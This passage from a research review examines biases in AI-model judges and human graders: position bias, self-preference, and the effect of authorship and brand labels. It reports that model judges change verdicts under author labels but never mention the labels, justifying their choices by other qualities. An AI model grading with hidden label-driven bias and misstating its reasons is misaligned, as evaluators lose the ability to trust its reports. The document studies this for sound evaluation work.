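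JudgeBench also separated the judges much more clearly, with kappas from 0.271 to 0.875, compared with 0.376 to 0.511 on MT-Bench. GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 were almost level on MT-Bench, at 0.451 and 0.457, but scored 0.309 and 0.606 on JudgeBench. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench. Someone who relied on agreement with human votes could easily pick a poor judge for checking mathematics or code.

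Norman and colleagues emphasise how far these kappas fall below their raw agreement figures, which were 79% to 85% on MT-Bench. Disagreement over ties probably accounts for much of the gap, because the raw figures leave out pairs that people called ties, while the kappas appear to include them. Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to chance, but chance alone can't produce one that large. With three equally likely verdicts, 85% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.78.

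The researchers suppressed the models' built-in reasoning where they could, to keep the judges comparable and to stop long reasoning from cutting off the verdict. The two Gemini Pro models kept a small allowance of 128 tokens. The results therefore provide little evidence about the same models with reasoning switched on. The ten-point gap between o3-mini's low and high settings suggests that full reasoning would raise accuracy on JudgeBench, but its effect on position bias is less certain.

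### The same corrections on two benchmarks

Soumik tested whether swapping and other corrections bring verdicts closer to the reference labels. The study, published in April 2026, used five judges from 2024 and 2025, and the runs date from April to June 2025. Besides a plain prompt, four of its strategies have full results on both benchmarks:

- Swap: grade in both orders and call any disagreement a tie.
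- Rubric: score accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity and depth of reasoning from 1 to 5, then give a verdict.
- Reasoning: analyse the answers step by step before giving a verdict.
- Combined: use the rubric and the reasoning in one prompt, in both orders, and call any disagreement a tie.

On 400 pairs from MT-Bench, the judges' verdicts matched the human labels at these rates:

| Judge | Plain | Swap | Rubric | Reasoning | Combined |
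|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 66.7% | 66.0% | 66.2% | 65.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% | 58.8% | 60.0% | 65.2% | 69.5% |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 66.5% | 64.0% | 65.4% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0% | 68.0% | 67.2% | 66.0% | 69.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% | 68.2% | 65.5% | 65.5% | 71.0% |

Swapping helped every judge a little here, and the combined method gave the three best results. The results were very different on 200 pairs from LLMBar, a benchmark in which one answer follows the instruction and the other often has superficial attractions:

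| Judge | Plain | Swap | Rubric | Reasoning | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.5% | 76.0% | 84.0% | 83.5% | 76.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.0% | 70.0% | 74.0% | 87.0% | 78.0% |
| GPT-4o | 73.4% | 62.3% | 71.9% | 76.4% | 65.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.5% | 60.0% | 58.5% | 70.5% | 53.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 80.0% | 78.5% | 82.0% | 83.0% | 81.0% |

Every judge lost accuracy when Soumik swapped the answers, with losses of 1.5 to 11.1 points from swapping alone. Soumik's text gives the range as 3 to 13 points, but Llama lost 13 points under the combined method, and the rubric by itself lowered Llama's accuracy by 8 points. The losses from swapping were statistically significant for Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Llama, even after a correction for testing many combinations.

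The difference comes from the tie rule. People had labeled 97 of the 400 MT-Bench pairs as ties, so a new tie was sometimes correct there, but on LLMBar it is always wrong.

Llama's results on MT-Bench show this in detail. Swapping raised its number of ties from 14 to 67. If the first of its two gradings repeated the baseline verdicts, which fits the published counts, the 53 new ties break down as follows:

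- 26 matched a human tie, so the verdict went from wrong to right.
- 14 replaced a verdict that had matched the human choice.
- 13 were wrong before and after.

The net gain was 12 pairs, or 3 points, all from pairs without a human winner. On pairs where people did choose a winner, swapping lowered Llama's agreement. LLMBar contains only pairs with a winner, so its results show this loss but not the gain on other pairs.

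A judge can lose points under swapping without becoming worse at recognising the better answer. GPT-4o's drop of 11.1 points on LLMBar would follow if its verdict changed with the order on about 22% of pairs and it was equally accurate in both orders. In that case, giving half a point for each tie would cancel the drop.

Ties may also explain part of Claude's large gain from step-by-step reasoning. On MT-Bench, Claude declared 98 ties with the plain prompt and 14 with the reasoning prompt. If it also declared many ties on LLMBar, where a tie earns nothing, making it choose would have raised its score. Reasoning was the only correction that did not lower any judge's score on either benchmark.

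Soumik concluded that position bias was negligible in all five judges, because none showed a lean above 0.04 on pairs of identical answers. A test on identical answers can miss a bias that affects ordinary pairs, and Llama's 53 new ties show that its verdicts depended on the grading order or on random variation between runs. One swap can't distinguish these causes, but repeating the grading in the same order would show how often the verdict changes without a swap.

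### Would averaging scores avoid the loss?

Averaging an answer's scores over both orders would probably avoid most of the loss on LLMBar, because it rarely produces a tie. It can also beat a single grading in random order, as it did with Kirin's evaluator, which rose from 57.1% to 64.7%. This means the averaged scores favored the preferred reply on about 60% of the conflicting pairs. But that evaluator had an extreme order offset, so averaging had much more to correct than it would with most current judges. Wang, Zhang and Choi gained less than a point by averaging GPT-4o's verdict probabilities.

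LLMBar could also be a hard case for averaging. Its wrong answers often look appealing on the surface, and a judge's remaining preference on close pairs may favour them. If so, averaging would settle more than half of the conflicts wrongly. Soumik's data can't be used to test this directly, because the study recorded each judge's final verdict and not a score for each answer. The rubric already required scores, so a similar experiment could test averaging with little extra work.

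Soumik also gave the judges pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and one with headings, bullet points and other markdown formatting. The share of verdicts for the formatted version exceeded the share for prose by 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.68 for Claude, 0.40 for Llama and 0.10 for GPT-4o. Swapping the answers hardly changed this preference. Reasoning reduced it from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude.

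Formatting may sometimes make an answer easier to use, so Soumik and a second annotator also compared 30 pairs themselves. They chose the formatted version 57% of the time, while four of the five judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time. The two annotators agreed on only 53% of the pairs, so this is weak evidence about what people prefer.

The combined method had side effects on Claude, the judge whose agreement with people it improved most. Claude's preference for formatting rose slightly, to 0.73. Claude also went from preferring a short answer to a padded version of it, by 0.12, to preferring the padded version, by 0.14. MT-Bench's human voters usually picked the longer answer, so this shift towards longer answers could itself have raised Claude's agreement with them. The 11.5-point gain on MT-Bench may therefore not all reflect better judgment, although Claude's score on LLMBar also rose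 by 4 points.

### Estimating a judge's order offset

Instead of combining two verdicts on each pair, an evaluator can estimate how strongly a judge favours a position and subtract that amount from all its verdicts. Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL*, gave each judge a single order offset b and each answering system i a quality score sᵢ. When the judge compares systems i and j, the log-odds that it prefers i are

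i shown first: sᵢ − sⱼ + b

i shown second: sᵢ − sⱼ − b

This has the same form as the content margin and order offset for scored answers, except that the units are log-odds. Averaging over the two orders can shrink a real preference toward 50%. If sᵢ − sⱼ is 1 and b is 3, the judge prefers i 98% of the time when i comes first and 12% when it comes second, for an average of 55%. Without the offset, it would prefer i 73% of the time.

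Estimating b, the judge's preference for the first position, does not require showing every pair in both orders. Suppose a judge compares system X with Y, Y with Z, and Z with X, always seeing the first-named system first. If each system has the same score in all its comparisons, the three quality differences add up to zero, so the three log-odds add up to 3b. But if X always came first and its opponents always came second, X's quality could not be distinguished from b.

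Cai and colleagues collected more than 410,000 judgments from 21 judges on three sets of human preferences, and estimated offsets that differed in size and direction. In one test, they kept nearly all the gradings from one order but only 5% from the other for the five judges most sensitive to order. Rankings that ignored order became much worse at predicting the human votes. Rankings from the model with offsets stayed stable, even after the researchers added eight artificial judges that chose the first answer 90% of the time.

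A judge's offset may vary from pair to pair, although the model assumes it is constant. In simulations, increasing that variation lowered the rank correlation with the true scores from 0.97 to 0.93, still above the 0.89 obtained from the limited human votes alone. The simulations measured only the quality of a whole ranking, so the errors could be more serious for individual verdicts.

*BayesJudge* (2026) estimates an offset for each judge, along with the ambiguity of each pair and the habits of each human rater. It shows that if a judge grades each pair in only one order, we can't separate its preference for an answer from its preference for a position within that pair. Adding a judge's corrected evidence improved the method's predictions for some people and worsened them for others. One test withheld a rater's labels on a set of summaries and predicted them from all the other data. Including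 GPT-4o-mini's verdicts raised accuracy on experts from 43.7% to 65.3% but lowered accuracy on crowdworkers from 68.9% to 42.3%. Even after the correction for position bias, the judge's preferences resembled the experts' much more than the crowdworkers'.

On real data, the researchers tested both methods only against human preferences, so neither set of results shows whether subtracting an offset helps a judge find the correct answer on a benchmark like JudgeBench.

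A known offset would also let an evaluator predict flips from a single grading. If b is 1 and a judge's log-odds are 1.5 in favour of the first answer, the model predicts log-odds of −0.5 for the same answer when it comes second, so the preferred answer should change. With log-odds of 3, the prediction for the other order is 1, so the verdict should hold. An evaluator could then run a second grading only on pairs where the first log-odds lie between 0 and 2b. This requires an offset that applies to the task at hand and the judge's probabilities, which most of the providers in Norman and colleagues' audit did not supply.

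Results for Claude Haiku 4.5 show that it is unsafe to borrow an offset from another task. On MT-Bench, Norman and colleagues measured a position bias of 0.041, near the middle of their 21 judges. On votes from Chatbot Arena, Cai and colleagues found Haiku among the five most order-sensitive of their judges. *BayesJudge* reports 908 comparisons of summaries in which Haiku's verdict depended on the order. Haiku chose the summary shown second both times in 794 of them, and the one shown first both times in only one. Its estimated offset implies odds of about 110 to 1 in favour of the second of two equally good summaries, if it does not declare a tie.

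The three studies used different prompts and material, so it is unclear which made Haiku's bias so much stronger on summaries. Instead of relying on these studies, an evaluator can grade a sample of pairs from their own task in both orders, using the final prompt. With 100 pairs, a flip rate of 12% has a margin of error of about 6 points, precise enough to distinguish a mild problem from a severe one.

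## Telling model judges who wrote the answer

To measure how an authorship label affects a judge's scores, researchers have to keep the answer the same and, ideally, remove any clues in its style about who wrote it. Chae and colleagues did this by having models grade selections of pre-written story ingredients.

### Grading without labels

Ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each made 30 selections of events, characters, settings and styles for a story, 300 in total. The same ten models then each scored every selection three times, from 1 to 7, on originality, coherence, "dimensionality" (whether the ingredients give each other meaning) and "tellability" (whether they give a story a point). In this first round, the judges were not told who had made each selection.

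In the raw results, Kimi K2.6 scored its own selections 1.09 points higher on average than other models' selections, and GPT-5.5 scored its own 0.86 points higher. This looked like self-preference, but most of the other judges also gave these two models' selections high scores. Two judges scored their own selections lower, Grok 4.3 by 0.67 points and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B by 0.90.

To separate self-preference from quality, the researchers fitted a statistical model of the form

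score = average + judge's leniency + selector's quality + selection's quality + β × own

where "own" is 1 if the judge made the selection and 0 otherwise. The coefficient β is the bonus that judges give their own work after allowing for everything else. With all ten judges, β was +0.181 points, with a 95% interval from 0.13 to 0.23. After the researchers removed two judges, Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, it fell to +0.003, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.06.

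The result therefore depends heavily on excluding those two judges. They were excluded because they barely distinguished between selections. On every dimension, at least 81% of their ratings fell on two adjacent scores. Their raw scores for their own selections were within 0.1 points of their scores for others', but a judge that gives everything roughly the same score will still appear to favour itself if its own selections are weak. Suppose the other judges score Llama's selections one point below average. The statistical model would predict that Llama does the same, so if Llama gives its own selections its usual 5.5, the model counts the one-point difference as self-preference.

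The exclusion seems reasonable, since the criterion was how widely a judge's scores varied, not how it treated its own work. The researchers also ran a check that kept all ten judges and let β differ between them. The average was still +0.181, but the interval widened to between −0.08 and 0.44. We think this result is safer to rely on. It neither establishes self-preference nor rules out a fairly large average effect.

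The same check suggests that β varies a lot between judges, with a standard deviation of 0.41 points. If β is normally distributed, about 95% of similar judges would have a β between −0.62 and +0.98, so some may well favour their own selections even without labels. The narrow interval around +0.003 comes from a model that assumes the same β for all eight remaining judges, and it probably overstates how precisely we know the average for judges in general.

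### The same selection under two labels

For the second round, the researchers used each judge's blind scores to pair one of its own selections with another model's. The two overall scores could differ by at most 0.25 points, and the scores on each dimension by at most one point. This gave 40 pairs per judge. Each judge then scored both selections in a pair under both labels, "your own selection" and "another language model", so each label was true half the time. The researchers showed the judge one selection at a time, and no label named a particular model.

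The average scores were:

| Who made the selection | Labelled "your own selection" | Labelled "another language model" |
|---|---|---|
| The judge | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Another model | 4.91 | 4.48 |

Changing the label moved the average score by 0.43 points, while the true source made almost no difference. The effect of the label was 0.57 points for dimensionality, 0.53 for originality, 0.32 for tellability and 0.29 for coherence. Excluding Llama and Mistral mattered much less here than in the blind round, raising the average effect slightly to 0.47.

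The researchers chose pairs that the judge had scored about equally when blind, so they expected little difference by true source. The tiny difference between the rows confirms that the matching worked, but it isn't separate evidence that judges ignore who really made a selection.

### Raising one's own score or lowering everyone else's

A gap of 0.43 points could arise because judges raise scores for work labelled as their own, lower scores for work labelled as another model's, or both. To distinguish these, Chae and colleagues compared each labelled score with the same judge's blind score. Six of the ten judges moved in both directions. The other four were:

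| Judge | Change under "your own selection" | Change under "another language model" |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +0.44 | +0.10 (not significant) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +0.28 | −0.02 (not significant) |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.02 (not significant) | −0.34 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −0.19 | −0.38 |

Averaged over all ten judges, scores rose by 0.15 points under the self-label and fell by 0.28 under the other-label. The penalty for other models' work therefore accounts for about two thirds of the 0.43-point gap between the labels. Removing only the self-labels would leave most of the effect in place.

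This split assumes that adding a neutral sentence about the selection would not have changed the scores. Llama's scores fell under both labels, so that assumption may be wrong for at least one judge. A third label with no information about the author would test it. The total gap between the two labels doesn't depend on the assumption.

The researchers repeated the experiment with 90 research proposals written by the ten models. They first had Claude Haiku 4.5, which was not one of the judges, rewrite the proposals in a common style. On a ten-point scale, labelling a proposal as the judge's own raised its overall score by 0.20, novelty by 0.24 and excitement by 0.21, but lowered feasibility by 0.12. The effect on expected effectiveness was not significant. Judges seem to have treated these proposals as more original but harder to carry out, which is more specific than simple favouritism.

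Explicit labels may also matter less than authorship implied by the conversation. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) found that stating who wrote a piece of insecure code typically moved risk scores by no more than half a point out of ten, but placing code in the judge's own earlier turn made the judge worse at telling working code from failing code.

### Brand names

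Chae and colleagues avoided model names because a name also carries a reputation. *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues, 2025) had tested the effect of names directly. ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 each wrote one short blog post for each of ten titles. The same three models then judged all 30 posts with no labels, with true labels, and with two sets of false labels that reassigned the three names. They picked the best post for each title and rated the posts for coherence, informativeness and conciseness.

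The name "Claude" raised scores and "Gemini" lowered them. With Claude as judge, the share of votes for Claude's own posts was:

| Name on Claude's posts | Share of Claude's votes |
|---|---|
| None | 46.7% |
| Claude | 60% |
| ChatGPT | 54.2% |
| Gemini | 18.5% |

A preference for one's own name does not fully explain this. Gemini chose its own posts 45.3% of the time without labels, 11.3% when they carried its own name and 51.4% when they carried Claude's. In this experiment, a model's poor reputation apparently outweighed any tendency to favour itself.

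The votes exaggerate the effect because only one post can win for each title and the researchers moved all three names at once. When Claude's posts appeared as Gemini's, ChatGPT's appeared as Claude's, so Claude's posts may have lost some votes because a rival's posts carried the name the judges favored. Ratings of each post changed by at most 12 percentage points, while the votes shifted by up to 50. The test also covered only ten titles, and all three models are now well out of date, so we would not assume that the same names help or hurt today.

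### Human, expert, machine or unknown

In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) labelled answers by type of author. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash judged 100 pairs of explanations from Reddit and 100 pairs of short stories, all written by people. A sentence in the prompt attributed each text to a human, a language model or an unknown source, and the researchers then swapped the labels. For GPT-4o and the explanations, they also tried the label "a human expert in the field".

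Model judges reportedly favored answers labeled as written by an expert most, followed by those labeled human, language model and unknown. GPT-4o chose the first of two explanations 62% of the time when its author was labeled "expert" and the other's "unknown", and 44% of the time when the labels were swapped. For stories, swapping the "human" and "language model" labels changed how often the judge chose the first story by 16 percentage points for GPT-4o and 22 for Gemini.

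The lower steps of the ranking have weaker support. The difference between a language model and an unknown source was only 4 or 5 verdicts out of 100 in every test. The researchers describe their measure as the proportion of verdicts that flip, but calculate it as the net change in how often the first text wins. Flips in opposite directions cancel out, so the labels may have affected more verdicts than the net change shows.

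Neither judge ever mentioned a label in its explanation, and both justified their choices by clarity, fluency and similar qualities. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) later reported the same ranking across more models, and the judges again almost never acknowledged the labels. Reading a judge's reasons is therefore a poor way to check for this bias, and it is better to swap the labels and see whether the verdicts change.

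A label can also affect a judge's ratings through what the judge expects of a particular author. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) had four models (o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, Grok 2 and Mistral) each write 50 statements on each of 24 social and political topics. All four then rated their agreement with each of the 4,800 statements under ten attributions: no source, a person, a person from France, China or the United States, an unnamed language model, or one of the four models by name. This produced 192,000 ratings.

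When judges were not told the source of a statement, average agreement was above 90% for every combination of judge and author. Attributing statements to "a person from China" lowered agreement for all four judges, and most for DeepSeek Reasoner, itself a Chinese model. DeepSeek's agreement fell by 6.2% overall and by 24.4% on international politics. It gave one statement supporting Taiwan's independence 85% when the statement was attributed to "a person" and 0% when it was attributed to "a person from China". Its stated reason was that a Chinese person should be expected to support the One-China principle.

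When told that they had written a statement, all the judges except o3-mini agreed with it less, which is roughly the opposite of what Chae and colleagues found. o3-mini agreed slightly more. There were exceptions on some topics. Mistral, for instance, agreed more with statements about the origin of COVID-19 when told that it had written them.

The results may differ because Chae and colleagues asked judges to rate the quality of a creative choice, while Germani and Spitale asked them to rate their agreement with a political position. A model told that it wrote a controversial statement may check it against the positions it is supposed to hold. DeepSeek rated its agreement with another statement supporting Taiwan's independence at 50% when no source was given and at 0% when told that it was the author, on the grounds that the statement contradicted the One-China policy. The two studies also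 used different models, so we can't be confident in this explanation.

### What attention to a label can show

*Label Effects* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2026) separated the effect of the stated author from that of the true author, using answers to 150 health questions. Each question had one answer by a health professional and one by GPT-4o, and either could be labelled "Human Authored" or "AI-Generated". Eight judges, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, gave each answer a trust rating. All eight gave higher ratings under the human label, and most of the differences were statistically significant. When the researchers averaged over the labels, all eight also rated GPT-4o's answers above the professionals', so a judge can favour machine-written text while giving lower ratings to text labelled as AI-generated.

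The researchers then looked inside six open models. When a language model produces its next word, it assigns a weight, called attention, to each earlier piece of text, or token. Sun and colleagues divided the attention on the label by the number of tokens in the label, did the same for the answer, and calculated

log ratio = log(attention per label token / attention per answer token)

The ratio was positive in all six models, so the average label token received more attention than the average answer token. It was higher for the human label than for the AI label.

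A positive log ratio means that the label gets more attention per token than the answer, not necessarily more in total. Suppose a five-token label receives 2% of the attention and a 200-token answer receives 40%. The label gets 0.4% per token and the answer 0.2%, so the log ratio is log 2, or about 0.69, even though the answer gets 20 times as much attention in total. A label is short and consists mostly of meaningful words, while a long answer contains many words that matter little to the rating.

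In a control condition, the researchers replaced the author with the meaningless placeholder "[TAG]". It received more attention than any other label, so high attention to a label need not mean higher trust. A second measure, the judge's uncertainty between the five possible ratings, was higher under the AI label and about the same for the human label and the placeholder. That suggests the meaning of the AI label had some effect. But Sun and colleagues say that both measures only accompany the change in ratings and don't establish its cause. The stronger evidence comes from changing the label and comparing the scores.

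### Does removing the label make verdicts more correct?

All the label effects above come from tasks without ground truth. Story ingredients, blog posts and political opinions have no known correct score, and the health study measured trust, not medical accuracy. So these experiments can't show whether removing a label makes grades more correct.

One reason for doubt is that a label changes the result of a comparison only if it helps or hurts one answer enough to reverse their order. If every answer in a benchmark comes from a language model other than the judge, and all carry the same label, a penalty applied equally to all of them will cancel out. Another reason is that authorship can be useful evidence. Suppose models A and B disagree on 100 questions, and A is right on 80 of them. A judge that reads only the answers might identify the correct one 70 times. A judge that always picks the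 answer labeled A would be right 80 times, so hiding the names would lower accuracy.

Such a judge could not detect whether B had improved. If a new version of B were right on 60 of the 100 disagreements, the judge that followed names would be right only 40 times, while the judge that read the answers might still be right 70 times. An evaluator who wants to compare A and B therefore has good reason to hide the names, even if hiding them currently lowers the judge's accuracy somewhat.

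In a few experiments, the correct answers are known. In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rate the logic of news comments, half of which contained a fallacy such as a false dilemma. Comments were labeled as written by a human, an AI or one of two combinations of both, or had no label. The gap between ratings of sound and fallacious comments did not change significantly with the label, so removing it would have done little to help the judges tell them apart. The gap varied more between judges. On a five-point scale, Gemini rated sound comments 1.24 points higher than fallacious ones, compared with 0.70 for GPT-5.2 and 0.66 for Claude. The study's 505 human participants were much more sensitive to the labels.

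A fallacy is visible in the text, which may leave a judge with less reason to rely on the author. Labels did more harm in *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026), where models answered questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, after seeing answers from peers. A separate classifier estimated how strongly the new answers endorsed falsehoods, on a scale from 0 to 1:

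| Answers from peers | No authority label | Authority label |
|---|---|---|
| All correct | 0.092 | 0.089 |
| Mixed | 0.178 | 0.171 |
| All wrong | 0.255 | 0.397 |

Without peers, the score was 0.142. Presenting the peers as authorities hurt performance considerably when they were all wrong and made almost no difference otherwise. Removing the authority label when all the peers were wrong undid a little over half of the harm, and the rest came from seeing wrong answers. The models were answering questions, not grading answers, so the figures may not carry over to judges.

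Two studies tested judges on code, whose correctness an evaluator can check independently. In an example from *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (2025), a judge rejects faulty code, then accepts the same code with a cue of authority added. *Bias in the Loop* (2026) tested several kinds of cue, including authority, position and length. Accuracy rose sharply when a cue pointed to the correct answer and collapsed when it pointed to the wrong one, especially on hard items. Whether removing such cues would raise or lower measured accuracy in real use therefore depends on how often they point to the correct answer.

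The clearest evidence that hiding authorship helps comes from debates between copies of a model. In *When Identity Skews Debate* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025), each copy answers a question, sees another copy's answer, and may then revise its own. The usual prompt labels one answer as the model's own and the other as a peer's. Choi, Zhu and Li removed these labels and showed the two answers in random order.

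With labels, Qwen2.5-32B adopted the peer's answer in 80.0% of disagreements on medical questions and kept its own in 19.2%. Without labels, the figures were 51.2% and 48.8%. An even split makes sense because neither copy is more likely to be right on average. Removing the labels reduced the rate of switching from a right answer to a wrong one by 64.3%, but reduced the rate of switching from wrong to right by only 14.9%.

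If one copy was right in every disagreement, these figures imply that a copy ended up with the right answer about 62% of the time with labels and 77% without. Some disagreements must have been between two wrong answers, so the true rates would be lower. The debate's final answer also comes from a majority vote, which may correct some of the bad switches. Even so, hiding authorship seems to have made individual verdicts more accurate here, as well as less biased.

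The labels in that experiment didn't indicate who was more likely to be right. Choi and colleagues also gave copies of a smaller model different roles and checked whether anonymity would stop them from following an expert. With labels, agents followed the "Doctor" in 52% of disagreements and the general-purpose "Assistant" in 64%, and anonymity cut both rates by a third. But the Doctor and the Assistant each answered about 80% of the medical questions correctly on their own, so the Doctor was no more expert than the Assistant. If one peer were better informed, hiding the labels could reduce the number of correct answers.

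## Telling human graders who wrote the answer or received the treatment

Authorship labels shift people's verdicts as well as models'. Haverals and Martin (2026), in *The Human-Authorship Halo*, gave people and models the same task, built on Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a 1947 book that tells one trivial story, about an argument on a bus, in 99 styles. They took 30 of the styles from Barbara Wright's English translation. For each, they gave GPT-4 a plain version of the story and a short instruction, such as to rewrite it as science fiction.

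Each of the 556 participants saw five styles and chose which of two passages, Queneau's or GPT-4's, matched the style better. Haverals and Martin assigned the participants at random to three groups. One group saw the passages as "A" and "B", with no mention of AI anywhere. Another saw true labels, "Human-written, by Queneau (transl. Wright)" and "AI-generated, written by GPT-4". The last group saw the same labels the wrong way round. Thirteen models did the same task, with three runs of each comparison. GPT-4's passages won this share of the choices:

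| Grader | No labels | True labels | Reversed labels | Reversed minus true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% | 13.7 points |
| 13 models | 49.4% | 29.8% | 64.1% | 34.3 points |

The last column compares two groups that both saw labels. Someone deciding whether to blind graders needs the comparison between true labels and no labels, which shows a smaller effect. Hiding the true labels raised GPT-4's share by 7.5 points among human graders and 19.6 points among model graders. The human graders went from a roughly even split to a slight preference for GPT-4.

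Each of the 13 models shifted more than people did. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the size of the gap may have changed since. The models' shift doesn't seem to depend on GPT-4's writing. Haverals and Martin also had 14 models judge Queneau's passages against versions by all 14, and reversing the labels moved the models' choices by 25.8 points.

### What the labels named

The original labels differ in more than whether the author is a human or a machine. One names a celebrated author and his translator, while the other names a commercial product and includes the word "generated". Haverals and Martin therefore tried two other pairs of labels. The first pair, "written by an award-winning AI" and "written by a human", favoured the machine. The second, "AI-authored" and "Human-authored", was symmetrical. Both pairs produced shifts of about the same size as the original labels.

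However, the new wordings were tested only on models. Among people, some of the 13.7 points may reflect respect for Queneau rather than a general preference for human authors. A reader who knew the book would also have good reason to trust the label, since Queneau invented these exercises and a passage under his name is likely to be a fair example of the style.

The models' short explanations changed along with their choices. For the Cockney exercise, Wright respelled much of the text to imitate the accent, while GPT-4 mostly added slang such as "bloke". The models chose GPT-4's version in 23.1% of runs with true labels and in 89.7% with reversed labels, while people's choices on this exercise moved by only 11.6 points. Claude 3.5 Haiku praised Wright's "extensive phonetic representation" under true labels, and Claude Sonnet 4 called Wright's text "nearly incomprehensible" when the labels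 were reversed.

To see how common this was, Haverals and Martin compared 5,846 pairs of explanations in which the same model discussed the same two passages under true and reversed labels. The model's choice changed in 32.5% of pairs. When both explanations discussed whether the passages obeyed a formal rule, the argument switched to supporting the other passage 30.1% of the time. Arguments about clarity switched only 9.0% of the time. The models wrote their explanations after choosing, so these figures show how they justified their choices, not necessarily what caused them.

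Literary style has no correct answer, so we can't say whether people were more accurate when they chose GPT-4 55.3% of the time or 47.8%. One exercise, the lipogram, has a rule anyone can check, which is that the writer must avoid the letter "e". Wright's version never uses it, and GPT-4's uses it nine times. Models chose the faulty version in 28.9% of runs under true labels and 63.9% under reversed labels. Among people, the share fell from 12 of 31 to 6 of 33.

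Haverals and Martin take this to mean that people applied the rule regardless of the label. That may be right, but a difference of this size between two groups of about 30 could be chance, and this was one exercise out of 30. For models, the true labels happened to point towards the text that followed the rule, so showing the labels may have done no harm on this exercise.

### Telling sound answers from faulty ones

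When correct answers are known, a label can affect grades in two ways. It can move the ratings of right and wrong answers by the same amount, which changes the average but leaves the grader just as able to tell them apart, or it can change the gap between them. The title of *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) describes a drop in how accurate people think content is on average, which does not by itself mean that they have become better at spotting errors.

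*That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) tested labels on posts that paired a true or false claim with an image made by a person or by AI. The researchers expected people to treat an "AI" label as a sign that the claim was false, even though a true claim can come with an AI-made image. People would then believe fewer claims, both true and false, without getting better at telling them apart. The results supported the idea that people rely on labels this way, and they kept doing so when some of the labels were wrong.

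A label did reduce people's ability to detect errors in the experiment on logical fallacies by Nahar and colleagues. The human participants were all in the United States. Each rated 32 comments on the same five-point scale as the models, with the same label on every comment or no label at all:

| Label | Sound comments | Fallacious comments | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.87 | 2.40 | 1.47 |
| AI | 3.81 | 2.53 | 1.28 |
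| AI with human assistance | 3.88 | 2.59 | 1.29 |
| Human with AI assistance | 3.86 | 3.37 | 0.49 |
| Human | 3.77 | 3.35 | 0.42 |

The labels hardly affected ratings of sound comments, but the "human" label raised ratings of fallacious comments by almost a full point. Hiding that label would therefore more than triple the gap between the ratings of sound and fallacious comments. Hiding the "AI" label would widen the gap much less. Fallacious comments received slightly higher ratings with that label than with none, but the difference was not statistically significant.

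This is good evidence that blinding can help graders tell good answers from bad ones, as well as shift their average rating. It also affects whether people or models look like the better graders. Without labels, people separated sound from fallacious comments by a gap of 1.47, more than any of the three models, the best of which was Gemini 2.5 Flash at 1.34. With the "human" label, people did worse than all three. Differences in how people and models use the rating scale could explain part of the contrast between them, but not the change in people's own ratings.

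People may have read less carefully when a label reassured them. Participants who saw either of the two labels that put a human first took about 25 minutes, compared with 28 minutes for everyone else. In Haverals and Martin's study, readers took about 90 seconds with labels and 116 seconds without. Neither result proves that faster reading caused the changes in judgment. Nahar and colleagues' participants were about equally confident under every label, so asking graders how sure they are would not have revealed those changes.

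The ground truth in this experiment is less firm than the solution to an equation, because experts checked which comments were fallacious, and experts often disagree about fallacies. The comments also contained far more fallacies than people normally encounter. With fewer fallacies, careful and careless readers might differ less on the average comment, though they could still differ on the faulty ones.

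Blinding can't help graders who lack the knowledge to find an error. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), participants gave accurate AI medical answers an average trust rating of 4.26 and inaccurate ones 4.06. Doctors' answers averaged 3.85. Because the two AI ratings differed by only 0.2 points, graders like these would be poor judges of medical accuracy even if authorship didn't affect them.

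There is some evidence that telling people who wrote a piece of code helps them debug it. *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code* (2024) followed 28 developers as they looked for and repaired bugs in code from Copilot, an AI coding assistant. Those who knew that Copilot had written the code did better on eight bugs, equally well on three and worse on the rest. They also used tools for tracing how code fits together more often, 4.6 times on average against 2.8, though the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.078).

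The label in that study gave the developers a reason to look harder at code that did contain bugs. The results don't show whether the label would also have made them too suspicious of sound code. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) uses the study to recommend that reviewers see where code came from, but cautions that such a label doesn't show that the code is defective and isn't itself a check of the code.

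However, an AI label may not reliably make people more careful. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), reviewers looked at human-written code to which the researchers had added faults. Labels falsely attributed some sections to a fictional AI tool called CodeForgeAI. Eye tracking showed that reviewers spent more time on labelled code without scrutinising it any more closely. An evaluator who wants more careful checking could instead ask for it on every answer, which would treat all sources the same.

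### The same patients, scored with and without blinding

Medical researchers have dealt with a similar problem for decades. In a clinical trial, an assessor may judge whether a wound has healed or a patient's angina has improved. An assessor who knows which patients received the new treatment may see more improvement in them because of hope or expectation.

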